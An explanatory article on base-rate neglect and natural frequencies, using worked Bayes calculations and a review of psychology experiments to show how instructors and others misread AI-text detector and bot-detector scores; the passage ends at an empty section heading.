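# Base-rate neglect and natural frequencies in reading bot scores and AI-text detector results

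## What a detector score says and what it leaves out

AI-text detectors estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Bot detectors estimate whether a person or software runs a social media account. Both usually report a number, and people tend to read it as the chance that the text or account is artificial. That chance also depends on how common AI text or bots are where the detector is used. Psychologists call it base-rate neglect when people give this background share too little weight or none. Many of their experiments use medical tests, and in these they found that presenting the same facts as counts of cases, called natural frequencies, is a partial remedy because more people then answer correctly.

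In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) describes an instructor who pastes a biology undergraduate's essay into a detector and gets the result "98% AI-generated". Schnell expects most readers to understand this as a 98% chance that the essay came from an AI. It may mean that, but the same percent sign could also be attached to the share of the essay's sentences that look AI-like, a raw model score rescaled to run from 0 to 100, a percentile against some reference collection, or a confidence level, which measures how strongly the model favours its own label.

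Detectors differ in what their scores mean, and users often misread them. Pangram's *What does your AI detection score mean?* (2026), a guide from a company that sells a detector, defines the percentage as a share of the document and treats "confidence" separately. Yet the essayist deBoer, in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, finds that many people read "100% AI" as "100% confidence". Other detectors return a label with a probability score, which users often take for the model's degree of certainty, and *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) warns that this reading can mislead. Users also misread scores from Botometer, a tool that scores Twitter accounts for signs of automation. A score alone also doesn't explain why a text was flagged. Creo and Ranganath (2026), in *Show, Don't TELL*, imagine a professor who accuses a student because of a "95% AI" score and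 then cannot defend the accusation at a hearing.

### Error rates and the base rate

Even if a detector only flags essays and gives no score, someone has to decide what counts as "AI-written". Schnell describes one writer who asks an AI only to correct the grammar, another who accepts an outline from it but writes every sentence, and a third who supplies the argument, gets a machine draft and rebuilds each paragraph. A strict rule would count all three essays as AI-written and a lax rule might count none, so changing the rule can change every figure that follows. The arithmetic here assumes a flag-only detector and a settled rule that puts every essay on one side or the other.

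The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all the essays checked that are AI-written. Sensitivity is the share of AI-written essays that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of human-written essays that it flags. (Some authors give the specificity instead, which is 100% minus the false-positive rate.) Testers measure sensitivity and the false-positive rate on essays whose origin they already know, but an instructor has a flagged essay and wants to know its origin. The instructor therefore needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged essays that are AI-written. The false discovery proportion is the share of flagged essays that are human-written, and it can be very different from the false-positive rate despite the similar name.

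Schnell's imaginary detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and in the first version of the example 1% of the essays are AI-written. Bayes' theorem, the rule that leads from the tester's figures to the instructor's, is

$$P(A \mid +) = \frac{P(A)\,P(+ \mid A)}{P(A)\,P(+ \mid A) + P(H)\,P(+ \mid H)}$$

A stands for an AI-written essay, H for a human-written one, + for a flag, and | for "given". P(A) is the base rate, and the left side is the positive predictive value. The numerator is 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095. The denominator adds the human-written essays, 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495, for a total of 0.059. Dividing gives 0.16, so about 16% of the essays this detector flags are AI-written. The other 84%, the false discovery proportion, are human-written, even though the false-positive rate is only 5%.

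In the same example, 100 of 10,000 essays are AI-written, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 human-written essays. So 95 of the 590 flagged essays are AI-written.

| | AI-written | Human-written | All essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Schnell then changes only the base rate. If 5,000 of the 10,000 essays are AI-written, the same detector flags 4,750 of them and 250 of the human-written ones, so 95% of its flags are right. At a base rate of 5%, a flag from this detector is equally likely to be right or wrong, because 475 of the flagged essays are AI-written and 475 are human-written. An instructor who does not know whether the base rate in the class is nearer 1% or 50% therefore cannot tell whether a flag is probably right or probably wrong, even if the vendor has measured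 the error rates carefully.

The odds form of Bayes' theorem keeps the detector's contribution apart from that of the setting:

$$\frac{P(A \mid +)}{P(H \mid +)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(H)} \times \frac{P(+ \mid A)}{P(+ \mid H)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a result occurs among AI-written essays than among human ones. For a flag from this detector, it is 95 / 5 = 19. With a base rate of 1%, the odds that an essay is AI-written are 1 to 99 before the test and 19 to 99 after a flag, which is again 16% (19 out of 118). With a base rate of 50%, odds of 1 to 1 become 19 to 1, or 95%. A likelihood ratio of 19 is substantial evidence in both classes, but in the first class the starting odds are so low that a flagged essay is still probably human-written.

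This division of labour assumes that the error rates stay fixed when the base rate changes, but they may change too. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999), in *Overcoming Difficulties in Bayesian Reasoning*, objected to the same assumption in medicine. Mammography misses more cancers in younger women, in whom breast cancer is also rarer. And when a test gives a graded measurement, the choice of cut-off for a positive result depends on the consequences of misses and false alarms, and therefore on the base rate. Detectors have cut-offs as well. A school where AI-written essays are rare has good reason to require a higher score before it acts, and a higher cut-off lowers both the sensitivity and the false-positive rate.

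### What makes a frequency natural

The 10,000-essay tally is in natural frequencies. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage define these as the outcome of natural sampling, in which an observer meets cases one after another without fixing beforehand how many there will be of each kind. Counts that are rescaled afterwards to even out the base rates are no longer natural frequencies. An earlier paper, *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995), gives the example of an old physician in a society without writing. She has seen 1,000 people in her lifetime, 10 of whom had a certain disease. A telltale symptom appeared in 8 of those 10 and in 95 of the other 990. When a new patient arrives with the symptom, she needs only the 8 and the 95 to work out the chance of disease, which is 8 / (8 + 95), or about 8%.

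*What are natural frequencies?* (Gigerenzer, 2011) defines a natural frequency more briefly as a joint frequency of two events, such as the number of patients who have the disease and also test positive. The essay example has four joint frequencies (95, 5, 495 and 9,405), which add up to the original 10,000 essays. The probability format gives the same facts as separate percentages, each relative to its own group. Here the percentages are 95, 5, 5 and 95, which add up to 200 because the AI-written essays and the human ones are each counted as 100%.

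Rewriting the percentages as counts does not by itself fix this. A test report might have the lines "95 out of 100 AI-written essays flagged" and "5 out of 100 human-written essays flagged". These are frequencies, but they are not natural frequencies, because they leave out that human-written essays outnumber AI-written ones by 99 to 1. A reader who combines the two lines finds 100 flags, 95 of them right, and concludes that a flag is right 95% of the time. That would be correct if the two kinds of essay were equally common. The full tally has the same count for AI-written essays, 95 of 100, but its count for human-written essays is 495 of 9,900 instead of 5 of 100.

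According to Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, counts can lose the base rate in two ways. Someone may normalize natural frequencies afterwards, as in the test report above, or the tester may sample systematically, deciding in advance how many cases of each kind to collect. Creo and Ranganath sampled systematically when they tested TELL, a detector that gives reasons along with its score, on 5,000 texts, half by people and half by AI. With the cut-off set for a false-positive rate of 1%, TELL flagged 63.8% of the AI texts. That means about 1,595 right flags and 25 wrong ones, so 98% of flags were right. Among 10,000 essays with a base rate of 1%, the same error rates would produce about 64 right flags and 99 wrong ones, so only 39% would be right. A balanced collection works well for measuring error rates, but its counts do not show what share of flags would be right in a classroom.

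Natural frequencies spare the reader multiplication. Gigerenzer counts three multiplications in the probability version of Bayes' theorem (one product appears twice), all of them on fractions. With natural frequencies, the reader adds the 95 right flags to the 495 wrong ones and divides 95 by the sum, which gives 16%. When wrong flags greatly outnumber right ones, the reader can skip the addition and estimate the answer as 95 / 495, or 19%. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage also found a shortcut for percentages, which is to divide the base rate by the false-positive rate. It works when the condition is rare, the test catches nearly every case, and false alarms far outnumber hits. For the essays, it gives 1 / 5, or 20%.

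"Neglect of base rates is perfectly rational in natural sampling," Gigerenzer and Hoffrage write. A reader of the tally can forget that only 100 of the 10,000 essays were AI-written and still arrive at 16%, because the count of 495 wrong flags already reflects the large number of human essays, 9,900.

The old physician got her counts by watching patients and learning what became of them. An instructor rarely has such counts, because the true origin of most past essays is unknown. Anyone who writes "of 10,000 essays, 100 are AI-written" for that instructor has multiplied 10,000 by an assumed base rate. If that assumption is wrong, the counts based on it are wrong too.

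Researchers have also used the term "natural frequencies" loosely, which has caused confusion. A 2011 article in *Annals of Internal Medicine* concluded that natural frequencies were not the best format for presenting the benefits and harms of a treatment. Gigerenzer replied that the article had tested simple frequencies, such as "20 of every 1,000 people who took the drug had diarrhoea". A simple frequency involves only one event, so the reader has no conditional probability to invert and the format saves no arithmetic.

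### Three different mistakes

A person who reads "95% sensitivity, 5% false positives" and concludes that a flagged essay is 95% likely to be AI-written may have made either of two mistakes. One is base-rate neglect, which here means weighing the sensitivity against the false-positive rate without considering how common AI-written essays are. This gives 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05) = 95%. The other, which psychologists call the inverse fallacy, is mistaking the chance that an AI-written essay is flagged for the chance that a flagged essay is AI-written. Schnell's detector has equal false-positive and false-negative rates, so both mistakes give 95%, and you can't tell from the answer which one the reader made.

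The two mistakes give different answers when the test's error rates are less symmetrical. *The psychology of Bayesian reasoning* (Mandel, 2014) shows this with a well-known breast-cancer screening problem, in which the test has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 9.6%. Neglecting the base rate gives 89%, and the swap gives 80%. Most physicians given the problem answered between 70% and 80%, which fits the swap better. With TELL's error rates, the two wrong answers are much further apart. All three rows below assume a base rate of 1%.

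| Test | Correct answer | Answer if one neglects the base rate | Answer if one swaps the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary essay detector (95%, 5%) | 16% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast-cancer screening (80%, 9.6%) | 8% | 89% | 80% |
| TELL (63.8%, 1%) | 39% | 98% | 64% |

Sometimes people swap the two conditional probabilities on purpose. Krämer and Gigerenzer (2005), in *How to Confuse with Statistics*, collected cases in which conditional probabilities confuse consumers, and argued that the same confusion helps others lie with statistics. Natural frequencies help prevent both accidental and deliberate swaps because they show the number of right flags next to the number of wrong ones, so the reader has no conditional probability to swap.

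A reader may also mistake a score, such as the instructor's 98%, for a probability. A score can be read as a probability if it is calibrated, so that, for example, 70% of all items with a score of 0.7 are positive. But calibration checked in one population may not hold in another. Schnell warns that a detector calibrated on equal numbers of human and AI texts need not give calibrated probabilities in a classroom where AI-written essays are much rarer or much more common.

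Suppose a score of 98% is calibrated on a balanced collection, where the odds that an essay is AI-written are 1 to 1 before the test. The score raises those odds to 49 to 1, so its likelihood ratio is 49. In a class with a base rate of 1%, the same score raises the odds from 1 to 99 to 49 to 99, which is a 33% chance that the essay is AI-written. For example, suppose 49 of every 100 AI-written essays and 1 of every 100 human essays receive this score. Of 10,000 essays with that base rate, 100 are AI-written and 9,900 are human, so 49 AI-written essays and 99 human ones score 98%. This calculation assumes that the essays in the class resemble those in the collection, which is a generous assumption.

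Natural frequencies are a way of presenting counts, so they cannot help with a score that nobody has tied to counts of essays of known origin. There would be no figures to put in place of the 49 and the 99. There is also less psychological evidence on graded scores, which many detectors return. Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015) noted in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* that all earlier research and applications had used a single yes-or-no cue. Even after calibration, a score of 100% would be hard to accept as a probability. By Bayes' theorem, certainty requires that a human could not have produced the essay, which Schnell calls "an audacious claim" for ordinary prose.

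An instructor has to find a base rate, which a textbook problem would supply. It might be the share of AI-written essays at the whole university, in this course, or among students with a similar record. The group used to estimate the base rate is called the reference class, and the choice of group can matter as much as the arithmetic. Mandel raises the same difficulty for patients. The ideal base rate would come from people just like the woman with the positive test, but no such group exists, so she has to choose among imperfect reference classes.

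Natural frequencies have helped people solve medical problems that supply every number and ask about a simple positive result. People who read bot scores and AI-text flags often lack the base rate, face a graded score, and may not know what the score measures. Experiments in which people saw a classifier's output can partly show whether natural frequencies help them too. The rest has to be inferred from medicine and other fields, and such inferences deserve less trust than a test with detectors.

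## The mammography problem and the first tests of natural frequencies

In 1973 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to guess a stranger's profession from a short description of his personality. Some participants read that the description came at random from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others read that it came from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The same description should lead to different answers in each case. If it fits both professions equally well, the chance that it describes an engineer is 70% in the first group and 30% in the second. According to *Base-rate respect*, Barbey and Sloman's (2007) review of this research, participants relied mainly on how much the person sounded like an engineer and did not give full weight to the make-up of the group. Kahneman and Tversky called judging probability by resemblance the representativeness heuristic.

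### Physicians and medical tests

In 1978, Casscells, Schoenberger and Grayboys gave the problem to 60 students, house officers and physicians at Harvard Medical School. One person in 1,000 has a disease, and the test for it has a false-positive rate of 5%. What is the chance that a person who tests positive has the disease, if you know nothing about the person's symptoms? The question doesn't give the test's sensitivity, but if it is 100%, then out of 1,000 people, the one who is ill tests positive and so do about 50 of the 999 who are healthy. The answer is therefore about 1 in 51, or 2%. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer report in *How to Improve the Diagnostic Inferences of Medical Experts* (2004) that 11 of the 60 answered 2% and 27 answered 95%.

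Someone can arrive at 95% by subtracting the 5% from 100%, mistaking the false-positive rate for the false discovery proportion, which is 98% here. A reader who knows only a detector's false-positive rate can make the same mistake.

The mammography problem comes from Eddy's (1982) chapter *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine*, which discusses whether to biopsy a breast mass that might be malignant. Eddy gave physicians a base rate of 1%, a sensitivity of 79% and a false-positive rate of 9.6%, and asked how likely cancer was after a positive mammogram. The right answer is 7.7%, but 95 of 100 physicians answered between 70% and 80%. Eddy thought most of them had confused the sensitivity with the positive predictive value, and found the same confusion in medical textbooks and journals.

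These are probably the most often repeated figures in the field, but they rest on thin evidence. As Hoffrage and Gigerenzer point out, Eddy's survey was informal, and his chapter doesn't specify who the physicians were. The Harvard result is consistent with Eddy's, though, and so are the responses to a questionnaire that Windeler and Köbberling mailed to German physicians in 1986. Only 13 of the 50 who replied realized that a positive result is more likely to be correct when the disease is more common.

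### Sixty students and fifteen problems

All of these studies gave physicians percentages or probabilities. In 1995, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage suspected that this format caused much of the difficulty, and compared it with natural frequencies. They tested 60 students at the University of Salzburg, 21 men and 39 women with a median age of 21. Most studied psychology, and none knew Bayes' theorem. The 15 problems included the mammography problem and others about an HIV test, a pregnancy test and an eyewitness identifying the colour of a cab.

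In their mammography problem, a woman of forty has a positive result in routine screening. The base rate is 1%, the sensitivity is 80% and the false-positive rate is 9.6%. With probabilities, the solution is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.80}{0.01 \times 0.80 + 0.99 \times 0.096} = \frac{0.008}{0.103} = 0.078$$

or about 8%. In natural frequencies, the counts are the same as the old physician's: 10 of every 1,000 women have breast cancer, 8 of those 10 test positive, and so do 95 of the other 990. The answer is again 8 / 103.

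Gigerenzer and Hoffrage wrote four versions of every problem, with three figures or two, in probabilities or in natural frequencies. Two figures are enough because a positive result is either a hit or a false alarm: how often a positive result occurs at all, and how often it occurs together with the disease. One group of students solved all 15 problems with three probabilities and again with two natural frequencies. The other group solved them with three natural frequencies and again with two probabilities. Each student worked through 30 tasks in two sessions a week apart.

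An answer counted as Bayesian only if the number matched the result of Bayes' theorem, allowing for rounding to a full percentage point, and the student's notes showed a calculation or drawing that led to it. The second requirement was there to exclude lucky guesses. An error in the final division did not disqualify an answer, because the experiment was not about arithmetic.

| Version | Figures in the mammography problem | Bayesian answers, all 15 problems |
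|---|---|---|
| Three probabilities | 1%; 80%; 9.6% | 16% |
| Two probabilities | 10.3% positive; 0.8% positive with cancer | 28% |
| Three counts | 10 of 1,000; 8 of 10; 95 of 990 | 46% |
| Two counts | 103 of 1,000 positive; 8 of 1,000 positive with cancer | 50% |

In all 15 problems, the version with three probabilities had the fewest Bayesian answers. Having fewer figures can't explain the advantage of counts, since the versions with three counts got many more Bayesian answers than those with two probabilities. But even with two counts, where the answer takes a single division, half of the answers were not Bayesian.

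Only some of the wrong answers came from base-rate neglect. The most common wrong method was to give the share of all women who both have cancer and test positive, which is 0.8%. This method uses the base rate but ignores false positives, so the result is ten times too low. Across the experiment, students ignored the false-positive rate in 31% of cases and the base rate in 32%. So a person who misreads a test may trust it too little as well as too much.

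Gigerenzer and Hoffrage also tested whether percentages of people work better than probabilities for one person. Fifteen students at the University of Konstanz each solved 72 tasks, half with statements such as "1% of women have breast cancer" and half with statements such as "the probability of breast cancer is 1%". They gave Bayesian answers to 60 of the 540 percentage tasks and 66 of the 540 probability tasks, so the wording made no difference. The students were also very inconsistent. Each student saw every problem in three arrangements with the same solution, but students used the same method all three times in only 16 of 360 cases. One student's estimates for a single problem ranged from 0.1% to 95.7%.

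### The same test with physicians

University students have little reason to care about mammograms. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer went on to test physicians in Munich and Düsseldorf, and reported the results briefly in *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences* (1998). Their later chapter gives the details. Of the 51 physicians they approached, three refused to give numbers. The other 48 had practised for 14 years on average and ranged from beginners to directors of clinics.

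Each physician interpreted positive results on four tests: a mammogram, a stool test for colorectal cancer, a newborn's test for the metabolic disorder phenylketonuria, and a blood test for a disease of the spine. Two of the problems gave three probabilities each, and the other two gave three natural frequencies each. Physicians gave the Bayesian answer 10% of the time with probabilities and 46% of the time with natural frequencies. Natural frequencies increased the share of Bayesian answers in all four problems. The increase was smallest for phenylketonuria, where the share doubled, and was more than fivefold for the two cancers.

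The physicians' 46% is not quite comparable with the students' 46%, because a physician's answer could be up to 5 percentage points off and still count as correct, provided that the notes or the interview showed the right reasoning. In the colorectal problem, 15 of 315 people with a positive result (4.8%) have cancer, so any answer up to nearly 10% could pass the numerical check.

Hoffrage and Gigerenzer call one participant, a 59-year-old clinic director, Dr. Average because his results were typical. On the mammography problem, which he saw in probabilities, he added the sensitivity to the false-positive rate, got 90% and said, "Oh, what nonsense. I can't do it." He solved the colorectal problem, which he saw in natural frequencies, and said, "But that's so easy". He had advised people about the colorectal test but had no experience with the newborn test, and he solved the newborn problem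 too when he saw it in natural frequencies.

Natural frequencies also changed the kinds of errors physicians made. With probabilities, they often gave the sensitivity as their answer or subtracted the false-positive rate from it. With counts, those who went wrong were more likely to report only the base rate of the disease or the overall share of positive results. Their wrong answers missed by 29 percentage points on average, compared with 51 for probabilities. Part of that improvement depends on the problems used, because when a disease is rare, the right answer is low and giving the base rate can't miss by much. In a class where half of the essays are AI-written and 95% of flags are right, a reader who gave the base rate of 50% would miss by 45 points.

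Hoffrage and Gigerenzer also describe a study in which nobody gave the counsellors a worked-out problem. One of the researchers visited 20 German public health centres as a client, took an HIV test at each and asked the counsellor what a positive result would mean for a man with no known risk. About 1 in 10,000 such men had the virus. With the error rates of the time, one uninfected man in 10,000 would also test positive, so the chance of infection after a positive result was about 50%. Fifteen of the 20 counsellors said it was 99.9% or 100%, and none of them used natural frequencies.

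### Why counts help

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage explained their results partly by the simpler arithmetic of natural frequencies and partly by evolution. They argued that people and animals learned about their surroundings by meeting cases one after another, and percentages became common only in the nineteenth century, so minds should be better adapted to counts from experience than to probabilities. This argument is part of a wider view called ecological rationality, which holds that ways of thinking work well in the environments they fit.

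Other psychologists thought that counts help because they make nested sets visible. The women with a positive mammogram are a subset of all the women screened, and the women who also have cancer are a smaller subset of those who tested positive. Anyone who sees this nesting can compare the two sets, whatever the notation. Barbey and Sloman add a theory of two systems of reasoning, in which people neglect base rates when they rely on quick associations and avoid this error when they see the sets and reason about them by rule.

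If the counts themselves help, probabilities should remain hard to reason with however they are arranged. But if seeing the sets helps, probabilities that show the sets should work about as well as counts, counts that hide the sets should work badly, and diagrams should help too.

Girotto and Gonzalez tested this in 2001 with problems about "chances", which express one person's probabilities as whole numbers. In one problem, a person has 4 chances out of 100 of being infected. Three of those 4 chances are associated with a positive test, as are 12 of the other 96. When asked directly for the chance of infection after a positive result, 8% of the students gave the correct answer of 3 out of 15. When asked first for the chances of a positive result and then for how many of these were associated with infection, 43% did. With counts of people instead of chances, the same change of question raised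 the share from 18% to 58%. The wording of the question made more difference than the choice between chances and counts.

Macchi (2000) and Sloman and colleagues (2003) varied whether the numbers in a problem divided one group into its parts. The percentages of correct answers, taken from Barbey and Sloman's review, show how much this affected performance.

| Study | Probabilities, sets hidden | Counts, sets hidden | Probabilities, sets visible | Counts, sets visible |
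|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macchi | 6% | 3% | 36% | 40% |
| Sloman and colleagues | 20% | 21% | 48% | 51% |

Each figure comes from only 25 to 48 people, and the wording of the question sometimes changed along with the structure. Even so, the gaps between problems that hide the sets and problems that show them are large, while those between probabilities and counts are small. Sloman and colleagues also added a diagram of overlapping circles to an ordinary probability problem, and 48% of the participants solved it. One of Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's participants had invented his own diagram, a visual form of Bayes' theorem, for a problem stated in probabilities. He drew all possible outcomes as a beam, cut it at the base rate, cut a further piece from each part for the positive results, and compared the two pieces.

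Defending natural frequencies, Hoffrage and colleagues replied in 2002 that chances are simply frequencies. Barbey and Sloman reject this, because "4 chances out of 52" of drawing an ace counts the possible outcomes of one draw, and nobody has to observe any draws. The distinction is sound, but a student who reads "4 chances out of 100" can easily imagine 100 people, and the experiment can't rule that out. The columns with hidden sets are even weaker evidence, because counts that don't divide up a single group are not natural frequencies by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's definition, so their theory also predicts that such counts will fail. In a commentary published with Barbey and Sloman's article, Barton, Mousavi and Stevens complained that the review confused such distinctions.

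Another difficulty with the evolutionary claim is that it assumes people are good at keeping count of what they encounter. In a 1988 experiment by Gluck and Bower, participants diagnosed 250 imaginary patients, learning after each one whether they were right. One disease was three times as common as the other. Afterwards, their estimates of how often a symptom went with each disease reflected how informative the symptom seemed, not how common the diseases were. People do judge frequencies well in simple laboratory tasks, such as estimating how often a word appeared in a list. But an instructor who has looked at hundreds of detector results can't rely on having absorbed the base rate, even in the unlikely case that they found out whether AI wrote each essay.

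Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer (2013), in *Ecological rationality or nested sets?*, addressed the dispute by comparing people who differ in how much they tend to think carefully. If an evolved, automatic process solves problems stated in natural frequencies, this tendency should matter little on those problems. They found that people with more of it did better with natural frequencies as well as with probabilities, which fits deliberate reasoning about sets.

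Reviewers still disagree about why natural frequencies help. In *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science*, Brase and Hill (2015) described the explanations as hotly contested and judged ecological rationality "clearly better" than the rival view. In their editorial for *Improving Bayesian Reasoning*, a collection that includes that article, Navarrete and Mandel (2016) called the debate "passé". They saw wide agreement that natural frequencies help by clarifying nested sets, with only the evolutionary explanation still in dispute. When Barbey and Sloman (2007) replied to their commentators, they had found similar agreement that making the sets visible helps, but much less agreement about the two systems of reasoning. Three of these critics explain why in *Commentary on Barbey & Sloman (2007)*, where they argue that showing one theory is weak does not establish another.

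The evidence that visible sets help is stronger, and it doesn't depend on any particular view of evolution. It is less clear whether counts help beyond making the sets visible. Macchi found almost no difference once the sets were visible, but in the Salzburg experiment two counts did much better than two probabilities, 50% against 28%. When Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave the physicians' four problems to 96 medical students and interns, the gap was 68% to 50%.

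This affects how much a designer would have to change a detector's screen. With Schnell's imaginary detector and a base rate of 1%, the screen might show that 5.9% of all essays get a flag and that 0.95% get a flag and are AI-written. If visible sets are all that matters, these percentages should help about as much as "590 flags, 95 of them right". If people need counts, the percentages should help less. The experiments on both sides make counts the safer choice. They also suggest that the screen should first show how many essays get a flag, then how many of those are AI-written. Neither theory gives reason to expect good judgement from "98% AI" alone, because a single percentage shows neither the flagged human essays nor the group they came from.

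A reader may not notice that a percentage leaves anything out. In 2002, Brase asked people to rate the clarity of statements such as "33% of all Americans" or "one of every 100 Americans" on a five-point scale. Percentages averaged 3.89 and counts 3.98. These were simple statements about one event, so the ratings provide little evidence about natural frequencies. They do show that people can find a percentage clear, but in the test problems people misused percentages most of the time.

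### Neglect as a matter of degree

Bar-Hillel wrote in 1980 that the generality of the base-rate fallacy was a matter of established fact, and proposed that people ignore a base rate when it seems less relevant than the evidence about the case. In the standard example, the cab problem, 15 of every 100 cabs in a city are blue, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was blue. The chance that it was blue is 41%, but people tend to ignore the share of cabs that are blue because it seems to have little to do with one accident. They make more use of the base rate when it is the share of accidents that blue cabs cause, because that seems to help explain what happened. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage accepted that neglect "seemed to come and go" but objected that explanations based on causality, relevance and similar factors had not produced a theory of how people reason.

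Koehler's 1996 review, *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered*, went further and disputed that people routinely ignore base rates. In Koehler's reading of the experiments, people nearly always give the base rate some weight, and how much depends on the task. *From base-rate to cumulative respect* (2007) cites Koehler for the view that neglect is not inevitable, and *The effect of base rate, careful analysis, and the distinction between decisions* (2007) notes that people can also give base rates too much weight. Participants did so in a 1999 experiment by Griffin and Buehler, who repeated the engineer-lawyer task in a frequency format. Bayes' theorem gives the base rate and the description equal weight when the odds are expressed as logarithms, but in a statistical analysis of the participants' answers, the base rate had a weight of 0.62 and the description 0.39.

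So the Harvard and mammography results show what people do when the base rate is a bare statistic about strangers. The statement that 1% of essays at a university are AI-written is also such a statistic, and an instructor may well feel that it has nothing to do with the student in question. A figure for earlier essays in the same course might seem more relevant, and if Bar-Hillel is right, the instructor would give it more weight, but the experiments with cabs and diseases don't test that.

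Knowing why false alarms happen can also make them seem more relevant. *Toward an ecological analysis of Bayesian inferences* (Hafenbrädl and Hoffrage, 2015) describes an experiment in which some participants learned that a healthy woman might test positive because of a harmless cyst. The explanation didn't change the false-positive rate or the calculation, but the share of Bayesian answers rose from about 25% to about 45%, even though the problem used percentages and had no diagram. A detector could likewise name a common reason for flagging human essays, such as formulaic phrasing, though the evidence that this would help comes only from the medical problem.

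## How much natural frequencies help, and whom

The students in Salzburg and the physicians in Munich and Düsseldorf got 46% of their natural-frequency problems right, but across later experiments the share ranged from 0% to 90%. McDowell and Jacobs pooled this research in a 2017 meta-analysis, which Jacobs reprinted as a chapter of a doctoral thesis, *On the Significance of Information* (2021).

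### About one reader in four

McDowell and Jacobs analyzed studies that had appeared by the end of 2015 and directly compared natural frequencies with probabilities. The 35 papers covered 9,611 participants and provided 226 estimates of how many people answered correctly in one format or the other. McDowell and Jacobs used Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's strict definition of natural frequencies, so they grouped counts that had lost the base rate, such as 800 positive tests per 1,000 women with cancer, with the probabilities. Other researchers still use the term more loosely. *How general is the natural frequency effect* (2024) defines a natural frequency as a pair of whole numbers equivalent to a percentage, so "5 out of 100 human-written essays flagged" would qualify.

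McDowell and Jacobs estimate that in the simplest kind of study, 4% of people answer correctly when given probabilities and 24% when given natural frequencies. The odds of a correct answer are about seven times as high with natural frequencies, which is a large effect by the standards of psychology, but about three in four people still get the answer wrong.

The 24% is McDowell and Jacobs's estimate for a study with none of the twelve features they coded, such as pictures, several problems in a row, or participants who were university students or professionals. It is the likely result for an ordinary reader who sees one problem and gets no help, roughly the position of someone reading a detector report. But only 38 of the 226 estimates came from groups other than students and professionals. About three quarters of the variation also came from differences between studies that the twelve features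 could not explain, so a designer can't count on 24% for any particular text.

Educated readers do better, but most still fail. In *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* (2015), Hoffrage, Hafenbrädl and Bouquet gave four problems to managers and business students, who gave Bayesian answers 38.8% of the time with natural frequencies and 19.7% with percentages. According to Navarrete and Mandel, the students gained more than the experienced managers. Johnson and Tubau's (2015) review, *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, calls success with natural frequencies "rather unimpressive", given that a reader usually only has to add two whole numbers.

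Of the features that McDowell and Jacobs coded, a picture made the largest difference, raising the share of correct answers by 22 or 23 percentage points in either format. Adding that to the basic estimates gives about 26% for probabilities with a picture and 46% for natural frequencies with one, so a picture alone helped about as much as natural frequencies alone. In *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (2016), an earlier analysis of 30 papers, McDowell and Jacobs found that natural frequencies had a smaller advantage when both formats came with pictures or when both used the short version, which states only two figures. The short version already spares readers of probabilities the multiplications that natural frequencies would otherwise save them.

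People do worse on harder problems, but natural frequencies still help. Hoffrage and colleagues found that they help when there are two tests, or when one test can give more than two results. A detector that sorts essays into "low", "medium" and "high" is an example of the second case.

### Turning counts back into percentages

Some people fail because they don't use the counts. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, tested 180 students at the University of Regensburg, most of whom were training to teach mathematics. Each student attempted one problem in counts and another in probabilities. In one count problem, 10 of 100,000 people are addicted to heroin, and all 10 have fresh needle pricks, as do 190 of the other 99,990. Students had to work out what proportion of the people with fresh needle pricks are addicted,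 which is 10 out of 200, or 5%.

Weber and colleagues worded the problems so that students could calculate with either probabilities or natural frequencies. The word "proportion" allows an answer of "10 out of 200" as well as "5%", and the probability versions mentioned a sample, such as 100,000 people in the heroin problem, to which students could apply the percentages. For every problem, students either drew a tree diagram or were given one. They also wrote out their calculations, so the researchers could tell which format each student had used.

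When the problem gave counts, 49% of the students converted them into probabilities and calculated with those. Only 18% of those given probabilities converted them into counts. Success depended far more on the format students calculated in than on the format they were given.

| | Calculated with counts | Calculated with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Problem gave counts | 61% correct | 9% correct |
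| Problem gave probabilities | 53% correct | 13% correct |

Weber and colleagues attribute the switch to the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar method keeps people from noticing an easier one. Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water with jars. After five puzzles that required a complicated procedure, most participants kept using it on puzzles with a much simpler solution. German schoolbooks teach students to solve statistical problems with probabilities, often even when the problem states counts, so the students in Regensburg had practiced the harder method for years.

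The students chose how to calculate, however, so the table doesn't prove that those who converted would have reached 61% if they had stayed with counts. Perhaps better students were more likely to see that no conversion was necessary. But the 42 students preparing to teach at academic secondary schools, who got 50% of their answers right compared with 21% for the others, were no more likely to calculate with counts (32% against 35%). The question may also have encouraged some conversions, because Weber and colleagues intended "proportion" to be neutral, but many people would answer with a percentage.

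An instructor who has learned statistics could also turn a detector's counts back into percentages. Given 95 right flags and 495 wrong ones, the instructor may work out a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and then face the same problem that the counts were meant to simplify.

### Finding the right two numbers

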